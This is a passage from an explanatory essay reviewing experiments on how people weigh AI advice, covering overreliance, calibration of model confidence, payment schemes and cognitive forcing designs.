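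The probabilities came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in 2024, which had no internet access. Agarwal and colleagues sorted its raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. This calibrated the probabilities shown to participants, so that about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability of being true were in fact true. Participants learned this in the instructions and answered questions to show they had understood it.

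Participants were right on 73.5% of statements, and someone who had simply followed the AI would have been right on 73.3%. The near tie hides large differences between cases:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure. They did worse when it put the probability of "true" below 33% or above 69%, meaning its confidence in either label, true or false, was above roughly 68%.

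Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI gave it an even chance. The effort model predicts this, but it doesn't predict the loss of accuracy, because someone who wants to save effort can follow the AI and be exactly as accurate as it is. These participants spent time on the statements and were less accurate than if they had just followed the AI, so at least some of them must have given its figure too little weight against their own impressions. Careless clicking could explain part of the shortfall, but the participants' own probabilities suggest overconfidence. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they marked as certainly true, 16% were false.

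People may give the AI too little weight because they distrust it, which Agarwal and colleagues call AI neglect, or because they trust it properly but think too highly of what they found out themselves. To separate these explanations, the researchers used a second round of the experiment in which people judged some statements without any AI assessment. Those answers show how good people's own information is. The researchers compared them with the answers people gave when they could see the AI's figure to work out how much weight each source received.

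Bayes' rule, the standard way of combining evidence, gives a benchmark for weighing one's own judgement against the AI's. If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, the rule multiplies the odds from each source. Suppose a person's own search makes a statement twice as likely to be true as false (odds of 2), while the AI gives it a 25% chance of being true (odds of 1/3). The combined odds are 2/3, or a 40% chance, so the person should answer "false". Agarwal and colleagues describe how people actually weigh the two sources by raising each set of odds to a power, where a power above 1 means too much weight and a power below 1 means too little. They compare their participants with professional radiologists from an earlier study that Agarwal led.

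| | Power on own odds | Power on the AI's odds | Belief that the statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Participants | 1.6 | 0.8 | 56% |
| Radiologists | 0.87 | 0.26 | 58% |

In this example both groups wrongly override the AI, the fact-checkers because they overrate their own evidence and the radiologists because they dismiss the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that perfect reasoning would raise the fact-checkers' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, correcting overconfidence would raise it by 1.7, and correcting AI neglect would raise it by 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may misjudge their abilities but trust the advice. This is only a guess, since the two studies also differed in the task and the AI.

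The drop in effort did little harm by comparison. When the AI gave a statement less than a 25% chance of being true, showing people that estimate made their own information about 2.7 points less likely to point to the right answer. Across all statements, the change was 0.1 points.

### Who should decide which cases

From the first round, Agarwal and colleagues predicted how accurate people would be under five ways of dividing the work. They then tested all five on 2,000 new participants:

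| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, with the assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People, with the assessment reduced to three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without the assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with the assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |

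Every prediction came within 1.6 points. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 points and cut the average time per statement from 45 seconds to 20. People were still useful, since the best arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. But showing them the AI's assessment made no detectable difference on the cases they kept. An office where clerks behave like this would do best to file the confident labels automatically, as BLS does with its injury codes, and could hide the label on the rest with almost no loss.

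Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. With web search, it is right on 86.4% of statements alone, while people who saw its assessments and decided every case would be right on 83.0%. With GPT-4o, people are right on 74.1% and the AI alone on 73.3%. The same habit of overriding therefore did no net harm with the older model but would lower accuracy by 3.4 points with the newer one. The best division of work still gives people 13.9% of cases, down from 45.5%, but it is only 0.4 points more accurate than the AI alone.

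These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities exactly as the 2024 participants responded to the same probabilities from GPT-4o. They probably also understate the new model's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that Agarwal and colleagues examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

### Trust in the AI as a whole

Most people get no training in what the AI's figures mean and form a general impression of the system from how it has performed so far. Srinivasan and Thomason measured how that impression changed. Twenty doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms, choosing among four conditions. For each patient, they gave a first diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

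The simulated AI drew a confidence between 50% and 95% at random and was then right with exactly that probability, so a doctor who believed the figure on the screen did not need to rely on general trust in the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason found that trust still mattered. In cases where the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

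The doctors had already worked out a diagnosis, so these differences reflect belief rather than a wish to save effort. But Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the cases from all twenty doctors, so some of the pattern may come from differences between trusting and sceptical doctors rather than from changes in each doctor's beliefs over the session.

High trust doesn't always lead people to give up control. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports 392 trials in which participants rated their trust in an AI and chose to reject its help, verify its work or delegate fully. Trust and delegation were positively correlated (0.52), yet participants still rejected or verified in 79.3% of the high-trust trials. Only three trials combined low trust with full delegation. Trust seems nearly necessary for full delegation but far from sufficient.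 This fits the calculation in which the clerk checks a label that is 90% likely to be right because checking takes so little effort.

### Telling right advice from wrong

A person who trusts the AI more accepts more of its labels, both right and wrong. Choosing the right ones to accept is a separate skill. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured it across ten earlier datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks that had two possible answers, such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgement, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

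Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, turns these two rates into separate measures of skill and willingness. Let *z* convert a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

discrimination = *z*(rate of accepting right advice) − *z*(rate of accepting wrong advice),

reluctance = −½ × [*z*(rate of accepting right advice) + *z*(rate of accepting wrong advice)].

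People accepted 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a discrimination score of about 0.43. A score of 0 would mean they couldn't tell right advice from wrong, and they would have scored 2 if they had accepted 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice. Their reluctance score is about 0.63, where 0 means no leaning towards accepting or rejecting advice. So on average people were poor at telling good advice from bad and were reluctant to accept either.

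People's unwillingness to switch to the AI's answer led to more mistakes. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI disagreed with them in about 340, and it was right in about 210 of those and wrong in about 130. People ended up right in roughly 175 of the 340, but they would have been right in about 210 if they had switched every time.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of the cases where it was wrong. That comes to about 210 right answers out of 340, so on these averages the tiebreaker did no better than accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement. The averages mix strong AIs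 with weak ones, and a tiebreaker is a safeguard against a weak one. But the office has to pay for a second opinion on 22% to 49% of cases, and much of the benefit comes from the second person not being attached to the first person's answer.

People can do far better in the right conditions. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and picked two AI teammates for each round. The players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, but the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Teams abandoned a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion in 1.7% of the cases where that could happen, and failed to adopt a right suggestion in 3.9%.

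Deciding whether to trust an AI's answer is probably easier in trivia than in most work. Players usually know when they have no idea. In about half of the cases, they had no answer or little confidence in it, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. A right answer to a trivia question also tends to fit the clues once someone has said it aloud, so it is easy to check. The teams could also draw on experience. When their AI teammates disagreed, they picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% of the time later.

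The displayed confidence scores were little help to the teams. One author watched recordings of the games and noted what each team relied on when it revised an answer. Teams were right 52.3% of the time when they relied on the scores and 92.4% of the time when they relied on their own knowledge. The AIs calculated confidence differently, so one AI's 93% could mean less than another's 87%.

Agreement from an AI misled teams more seriously. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right answer, teams failed to choose the right answer 64.5% of the time. Siding with two against one is reasonable if the two reached their answer independently and are about as reliable as the third, but the players couldn't be sure that either condition held.

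Gor and colleagues also had teams decide whether to let an AI answer before they had seen its answer, so they could judge it only by its record. In the quick-fire part of the game, an AI could buzz in and lose the team points, and the team could mute it for the rest of the game. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team muted it at once. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but only 9% of the decisions came at the best moment. Most came too late, after the AI's mistakes had already lost the team points. Those that came too early did so by an average of ten questions in a round of twenty.

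### What people can learn without knowing the right answer

The trivia players, doctors and fact-checkers soon found out whether the AI had been right, but the clerk might never find out. If the clerk accepts every label with confidence above 77.5% without reading the report, and nobody complains, the clerk can't tell whether an AI that shows 90% confidence is right 90% of the time or only 70%.

The clerk could test the AI's 90% confidence by solving some of those reports instead of accepting its answers. If the 90% is accurate, the clerk loses 0.5 units on each report solved this way, or 10 units on twenty. If the AI is really right 70% of the time, the clerk loses nothing by testing, because solving a report brings 0.1 and accepting brings −0.2. Knowing this, the clerk can then gain another 0.3 on every later report marked 90% by solving it. A clerk who considers each report separately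 will never start testing, because accepting looks better every time.

Solving the reports also shows the clerk only whether they and the AI agree, not which of them is right. Take the clerk who is right 75% of the time but believes it is 90%, and suppose the AI is right on 90% of the reports where it states 90% confidence. If their errors are unrelated, the two agree on about 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5% of those reports. If the clerk really were right 90% of the time, that rate of agreement would mean the AI was right on 0.675/0.9 = 75%. So the clerk concludes that the AI is right only 75% of the time when it states 90% confidence. That is below their threshold of 77.5%, so they stop accepting labels that they should accept. The clerk's overconfidence has made them distrust the AI, and solving more reports will seem to confirm that distrust.

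*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends for or against a biopsy for each patient. The doctor learns whether the machine was right only if the biopsy goes ahead. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that under some conditions the doctor never finds out whether the machine's judgement is better than their own, and continues to overrule it from time to time indefinitely. The doctor may also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't.

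People may keep overriding an AI because their working conditions prevent them from learning whether they or the AI decides better, although researchers often attribute persistent overriding to a dislike of machines. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both authors teach, drew attention to the first explanation when it announced the paper *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* The paper's argument is purely mathematical and doesn't establish how much of the overriding in real hospitals comes from such conditions.

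*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates people who get stuck accepting AI answers. Its 400 artificial workers repeatedly choose whether to solve a task themselves, accept an AI's answer or verify it. Workers who verify learn how good the answer was, while those who accept it unchecked get a weaker signal that makes the AI look somewhat better than it is. With a poor AI and hard tasks, workers who also learned from their neighbours' results verified 29% of the time.

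Biswas then let the simulated workers see how many of their neighbours accepted without verifying, and made accepting more attractive as that number rose. When this influence was strongest, verification fell to 0.2%. Making verification easier raised it only to about 12% in a milder version of the same situation, whereas making other people's verification visible could bring it back to 100% if the effect was strong enough. Biswas assumed both the flattering signal and the neighbours' influence, so the simulation shows only what would follow from them, and experiments would have to test whether real workers behave this way.

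Feedback may not correct people's overconfidence in their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues showed participants the right answer after each of 30 statements, and they became faster but hardly more accurate.

### Whether to believe the confidence of current models

Unlike the clerk's classifier, a large language model can give its confidence in words, as in "I am 90% sure", and that is often the only figure a user can get. *ConfidenceBench* (Ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models, since replaced by newer ones, on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875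 on average.

| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| Honest guessing | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can score well even if its stated confidence is miscalibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

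Ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in most uses, but it can do more harm to the clerk's payoff. If an AI shows 75% confidence on labels that are right 90% of the time, the clerk solves those reports for a payoff of 0.1 each, when accepting the labels would have given 0.6. That loss of 0.5 exceeds the 0.3 that the clerk lost with the AI that showed 90% and was right 70% of the time. With a larger β, overconfidence would be worse.

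Confidence can be far less accurate on tasks at the edge of a model's abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved nine of the 87, or 10.3%.

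| Stated chance of success | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The gap is probably larger than it would be on a random set of problems, because the model chose the problems with its highest estimates, and choosing this way tends to select estimates that are too high. Still, when a problem the model solved is compared with one it didn't, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the figures are useful for ranking problems but badly wrong as probabilities.

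A person can correct that kind of error with records of past cases. If labels marked 90% have been right 70% of the time, an office can change the display to 70%, and it can repeat the correction when the cases or the model change. Agarwal and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's scores in this way. Correction can't restore information that the stated figure never contained. On a sample of 5,000 statements, GPT-4o's assessments were 73.3% accurate when Agarwal and colleagues calculated them from the probabilities the model assigned to the words "true" and "false". When they asked the model to write down a probability, accuracy fell to 67.5%, barely above the 66% from calling every statement true.

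Small models can be even worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) express close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. If a model gives every label 99% confidence, an office can work out that only 80% of the labels are right, but a clerk who doesn't read the reports can only accept all the labels or none of them.

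## Experiments that change the cost of thinking for oneself

Someone may accept too many labels to save effort, because they trust the AI too much, or because they trust their own judgement too little, and the record of their choices looks the same in each case. An experiment can help separate these explanations by changing only the effort that thinking takes, or the reward for a right answer, while keeping the AI's accuracy fixed. The model then predicts the direction of the effect even if nobody has measured λ. People should accept more wrong labels when cases take more work to solve, and fewer when checking gets easier or the reward for right answers rises.

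Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five such experiments with 731 online participants, who solved mazes with one starting point and four exits by picking the exit that led out. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback, so they had seen the AI make mistakes, but they got no feedback in the main task and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. The main measure was overreliance by outcome, which is how often participants chose the AI's exit when it was wrong.

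### Bigger mazes

The first study used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Half of the 340 participants saw only the exit the AI suggested. The other half also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

Vasconcelos and colleagues show the rates in charts, and their tables give coefficients from a statistical model instead. These are differences in log-odds. A rate of 67% is odds of about 2 to 1, and a coefficient of 1.74 means that the odds differ by a factor of e^1.74, or 5.7. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, an earlier account of the same experiment, also give the model's starting values, which make it possible to convert the coefficients into approximate rates:

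| Maze | Wrong suggestions followed, exit only | Wrong suggestions followed, path drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 25 × 25 | 20% | 9% |
| 50 × 50 | 67% | 27% |

These are the model's estimates for a typical participant on a typical maze, and the raw percentages may differ.

Overreliance rose steeply with the size of the maze, as the model predicts. But bigger mazes take longer to solve, which raises λ, and people get them wrong more often, which lowers *a*. Vasconcelos and colleagues selected mazes for this difference in accuracy, keeping small ones only if all six test solvers got them right and larger ones only if at least one got them wrong. Raising λ and lowering *a* both reduce the acceptance threshold, so this comparison can't show that effort matters on its own.

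The drawn path clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes. The estimate for the medium mazes also showed a reduction, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted no difference in the smallest mazes, where the path saves little effort, and they count the result as support. That support is weak because participants hardly ever followed a wrong suggestion in those mazes, so there was almost no overreliance for the path to reduce.

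Participants in this study earned $4 whatever they answered. Anyone who cared only about money and effort would have accepted every suggestion, yet on small mazes almost nobody did. Participants evidently had some other reason to want to be right, and perhaps some of them enjoyed the mazes. This still fits the model, because the value of a right answer doesn't have to be money, but it means nobody knows how large that value was.

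### The same path, drawn or written out

The second study comes closer to changing effort alone. A new group of 170 participants got the AI's path as written directions ("left, up, right, up…") beside the maze. The directions describe the same route as the drawn line, so a patient reader could find the same error, but following them step by step takes far more work.

In both the middle-sized and the largest mazes, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about five times as high with written directions as with the drawn path. Participants with written directions did no better than those who saw only the suggested exit. The written directions and the drawn path came with the same suggestion from an equally accurate AI, so the difference between them is the best evidence in the series that people accept wrong answers partly because finding the error takes too much effort.

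In the clerk's terms, the drawn path lowers *k*, the effort of a check, and probably raises φ, the share of errors it catches. The third study used only the largest mazes and took both changes further. In one version, the line stopped where it hit a wall. In another, the line continued beyond the wall in blue, and overreliance in that version was 0%.

That figure, the only raw rate that Vasconcelos and colleagues give in their text, comes from 15 people. Each saw about three wrong suggestions, for roughly 45 decisions in total. If people followed 5% of such suggestions, and each decision were independent, there would still be a 10% chance that none of the 45 would be followed. The result does show that hardly anyone submits an answer they can plainly see is wrong when a better one is available. But the blue line makes the error very easy to see, and an AI that could mark its own errors so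 reliably could correct them instead.

Explanations in real use are seldom this easy to check. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which explanations reduced overreliance when decisions were easy but not when they were hard. Their explanations were feature-based, meaning they showed which parts of the input had influenced the AI. If the clerk's software highlighted "fell" in the earlier report of a worker knocked over by a pallet, a clerk who didn't know the office's rule for such cases would find the wrong label, "fall", more convincing. The highlight would make the report quicker to read, but φ would stay low in the cases where the clerk needs help.

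A maze is unusual because anyone can see that a line has crossed a wall, even someone who couldn't solve the maze. So the difficulty of the task matters less than whether the explanation exposes errors to someone who doesn't already know the answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues similarly found that showing people comparable examples reduced overreliance, while pointing to features did not. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few techniques that make checking an answer much easier than doing the task, and suggests building some.

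Vasconcelos and colleagues turned to mazes after registering two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard one. They stopped both studies early because no large effect was appearing. They suggest that five paragraphs took hardly more effort than one because people skimmed for keywords. In the first study, at least 7 of the 17 participants who had the hard version without explanations said they had skimmed, scanned or searched. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the published effects come from a task chosen because its difficulty was easy to manipulate, so they are probably larger than they would be in an office.

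### What a right answer earns

In the fourth study, 114 participants solved the largest mazes for 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The higher rate cut the odds of following a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 2.5. Someone who would follow 67% of wrong suggestions at the low rate would therefore follow about 44% at the high rate.

Behaviour changed in the expected direction, but only modestly for a fiftyfold raise in the bonus. With an AI that was right about 80% of the time, perfect checking could earn a participant at most about 0.2 cents more per maze at the low rate and about 10 cents more at the high rate. Basic pay came to 20 cents a minute, so checking a large maze for 0.2 cents made no financial sense, while 10 cents would pay for half a minute of checking. If money had been the only motive, behaviour should have changed almost completely.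 Participants must have had their own reasons to be right, and the bonus only added to them.

Drawing the path had a much larger effect in the same study. It cut the odds by a factor of about 12, which would take the same person from 67% to about 14%. An office that wants its clerk to catch more errors may therefore do better by making errors visible, where it can, than by raising the stakes.

The fifth study tried to put a price on explanations. The 76 participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer. The price moved after each choice, towards the point where a participant would find the two options equally attractive. The coefficients in the 2022 account imply these average values:

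| Explanation | Credits given up, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Drawn path, middle-sized maze | about 27 |
| Drawn path, small maze | about 10 |
| Drawn path, middle-sized maze (second group) | about 25 |
| Written directions, middle-sized maze (second group) | about 7 |

In the middle-sized mazes 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so participants valued a drawn path at about 2.5 cents, or seven or eight seconds' pay. They gave up the most credits for the kind of explanation that had reduced overreliance most in the earlier studies. This matters because researchers can use the model to explain almost any result if they are free to guess afterwards how much effort each option took, and here participants revealed something about that effort through a separate choice.

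The prices don't measure effort alone, because participants earned credits only for right answers. If the drawn path raised someone's accuracy from 80% to 95%, they would earn more on average by giving up as many as 15 credits for it, even if it saved them no effort. The rule for adjusting the price, as printed, also doesn't work as described. A participant who always chose the explanation would end up at a price of about 33 credits instead of close to zero, so the method can't record a value above about 67.

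### A bonus that cancels the effort discount

Holstein and colleagues start from the threshold formula and ask what an employer would have to pay to remove the gap between the threshold and the person's own accuracy. Suppose the clerk earns a bonus θ for each report they solve correctly. Solving succeeds with probability *a*, so the bonus adds *a*θ to its expected utility, and accepting is at least as good when

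(1 + β)*p* − β ≥ (1 + β)*a* − β − λ + *a*θ.

Rearranging gives the new threshold,

*p* ≥ *a* + (*a*θ − λ)/(1 + β).

The last term disappears when *a*θ = λ, so the bonus that cancels the effort discount is

θ = λ/*a*.

For the clerk this is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The clerk receives it on nine out of ten solved reports, which exactly offsets the effort and raises the threshold from 77.5% to 90%.

In the earlier batch of a hundred reports, the bonus would lead the clerk to solve 40 reports instead of 20 and get 93 right instead of 91. If the office values right and wrong answers as the clerk does, those two extra right answers are worth 8 units, but the office would pay about 20 units in bonuses. Half of that would go on reports marked 60%, which the clerk would have solved anyway. Limiting the bonus to reports marked 80% would cut the cost to 10 units, which is still more than the office gains.

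The bonus also has to vary from report to report. It would be 1.43 for the rambling report from earlier, where *a* = 0.7 and λ = 1, and about 0.10 for the easy one, where *a* = 0.98 and λ = 0.1. An office can't observe *a* or λ directly, as Holstein and colleagues acknowledge.

In their photograph experiment, the 180 participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 images, and saw one of four levels of confidence beside each of the AI's labels. Holstein and colleagues did not use the formula to set the bonuses. Instead they kept the maximum earnings at £1.80 in every group and divided the money differently:

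| Pay for a right answer | After following the AI | After choosing to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pay | 6p | 6p |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus, AI under 50% confident | 3p | 9p |
| Targeted bonus, AI at least 50% confident | 3p | 3p |

In the fixed-bonus group, solving paid the same as at the standard rate and accepting paid half as much, so the "bonus" was a pay cut for accepting. The model predicts less acceptance whether solving pays more or accepting pays less, but the experiment can't show what would happen if an employer added a bonus for solving and left other pay alone.

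| | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Final accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Followed the AI where people beat it | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Submitted the AI's label after choosing to solve | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Participants clearly responded to the change in pay, but the rates in the first row exaggerate how much. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants who behaved more consistently, and the most to those who always or never followed the AI. As a result, the 13.0% for the fixed bonus is lower than that group's rate on any of the three kinds of photograph (17.7%, 29.7% and 15.4%). The drop is still large in simple averages across the three kinds, which are about 48%, 21% and 33%.

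The targeted bonus raised accuracy by only one percentage point, and the fixed bonus lowered it by about one. Holstein and colleagues report both differences as highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation between groups of 60 people. An ordinary test on a difference that size gives a *t* statistic of about 0.5. They report 5 and 6, so their weighting seems to have counted each person as many people. Even the gain from 49.9% to 57.3% would not be statistically significant in an ordinary test. That gain is the most important result for the theory, so it is worth testing in a larger experiment.

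There was also less overreliance to remove than the theory implies. On the photographs where people did better than the AI, its label was always wrong, and participants on standard pay accepted it only 22% of the time, probably because they had noticed its low confidence. They solved the other 78% themselves and got about 64% of those right, so more than half of their mistakes were on photographs they had chosen to solve. If they had never accepted a label on these photographs, and had solved the extra ones equally well, their accuracy would have risen only from 50% to about 64%. The targeted bonus produced roughly half of that gain.

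The last row of the table points to a flaw in the bonus itself, because participants could collect it by choosing to solve and then copying the AI's label. The formula assumes that whoever collects the bonus has done the work. If the clerk can copy, copying pays 1 + θ when the label is right and takes no effort, so it always beats accepting openly. The choice is then between copying and honest solving, and the threshold between them is

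*a* − λ/(1 + β + θ).

With θ = 0.56 this is 79%, barely above the original 77.5%. The bonus should have removed the effort discount but leaves almost all of it in place, even though the office's records show the clerk solving every report.

The fixed-bonus group fits this description. Its members chose to solve far more often than people on standard pay, yet they completed slightly more photographs in five minutes (26.9 against 25.4). The targeted group completed 23.6 and reported a heavier mental load, which suggests that more of its members were really doing the extra work.

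Paying only for correct overrides would remove the reward for copying. But among reports marked 80%, the AI is wrong on a fifth, so the clerk would earn the bonus on only about 18% of those they solved. The bonus would have to be about 2.8 units, five times the original, to make the effort worthwhile. A bonus that large would tempt the clerk to disagree with labels that are probably right.

### Making acceptance slower

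A designer can also make accepting an AI's recommendation take more effort, while leaving the problem as hard to solve as before. Cognitive forcing does this by adding a step that interrupts a quick decision and prompts the person to think. Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals, gave a suggestion and an explanation.

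Some participants saw the suggestion at once. The forcing designs made others click a button to see it, enter their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen claimed that the AI was processing the image. These are the results for picking the ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
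| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but did not change overall accuracy. The AI was right on three meals in four, and we can infer from the figures that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. People became more reluctant to follow the AI in general, and lost about as much accuracy by ignoring good suggestions as they gained by ignoring bad ones.

The cost account explains this well. A delay that costs the clerk *w* whenever they accept a label has the same effect as the loss of reputation considered earlier, and moves the threshold to *a* − (λ − *w*)/(1 + β). With *w* = 0.25, the threshold rises from 77.5% to about 84%, so the clerk solves the reports marked 80%. This again brings two more right answers in the batch of a hundred, worth 8 units. But the clerk also waits through the delay on the 60 reports marked 95%, where accepting was already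 the right choice. The delay and the effort of solving 20 more reports together use up 25 units. Vasconcelos and colleagues also suggest that forcing works by making reliance more costly.

Effort explains other details less well. Waiting 30 seconds is much more of a burden than clicking once, so the wait should have had a larger effect. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, though the groups may have been too small to reveal one. People who answered first had already done whatever thinking they were going to do, so switching to the AI's answer saved them no effort. If they still switched to wrong suggestions about as often as the other forcing groups accepted them, effort can't be the reason. They must have believed the AI over themselves, or entered a careless first answer because they knew help was coming.

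Forcing may also help people more if they enjoy mental effort, a trait called need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait and found that when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in it, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest. In the model's terms, people who enjoy thinking have a lower λ, so a small push is enough to make them solve the problem themselves. On the ingredient choice alone, though, both groups improved by similar amounts.

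Later tests had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave the person to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarising research of this kind, notes that partial solutions protected people less well than complete ones. This fits the cost account if complete solutions are easier to check, and it suggests that withholding help to make people think can backfire.

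*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested cognitive forcing designs on 214 people who were writing with an AI's help. One design reduced overreliance without adding to their mental load. However, *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The three forcing designs it tested all failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations, particularly on people low in need for cognition. Extra thought helps only if it leads to a better answer, and predicting violence is so difficult that people may think for longer and still have no good reason to reject the AI's recommendation.

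### Anchoring and habit

Two other explanations for overreliance don't assume that people weigh whether thinking for themselves is worth the effort. Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to drift towards the first figure or answer they saw, even if they then think hard. Habit means that people settle on a general rule, such as "the AI is usually right", and apply it without considering each case. Buçinca and colleagues favour an explanation close to habit, arguing that people rarely examine individual suggestions and instead form an overall view of when to follow the AI.

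Many of the results above fit all three accounts. People may accept more suggestions on harder mazes because solving them takes more effort, because uncertainty makes people easier to anchor, or because they follow a rule of trusting the AI when a maze looks big. If people must answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, accepting it no longer saves them the effort of solving, but answering first also removes the anchor and interrupts the habit of trusting the AI.

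The comparison between drawn and written paths is more informative. Both groups saw the same suggested exit, so they had the same anchor and the same grounds for a general opinion of the AI. They differed in how hard it was to find the error, and their overreliance differed greatly. Anchoring could explain some of the wrong answers in both groups, but not the difference between them. However, the result doesn't show that anyone calculated costs and benefits, because people may simply have noticed a red line running through a wall.

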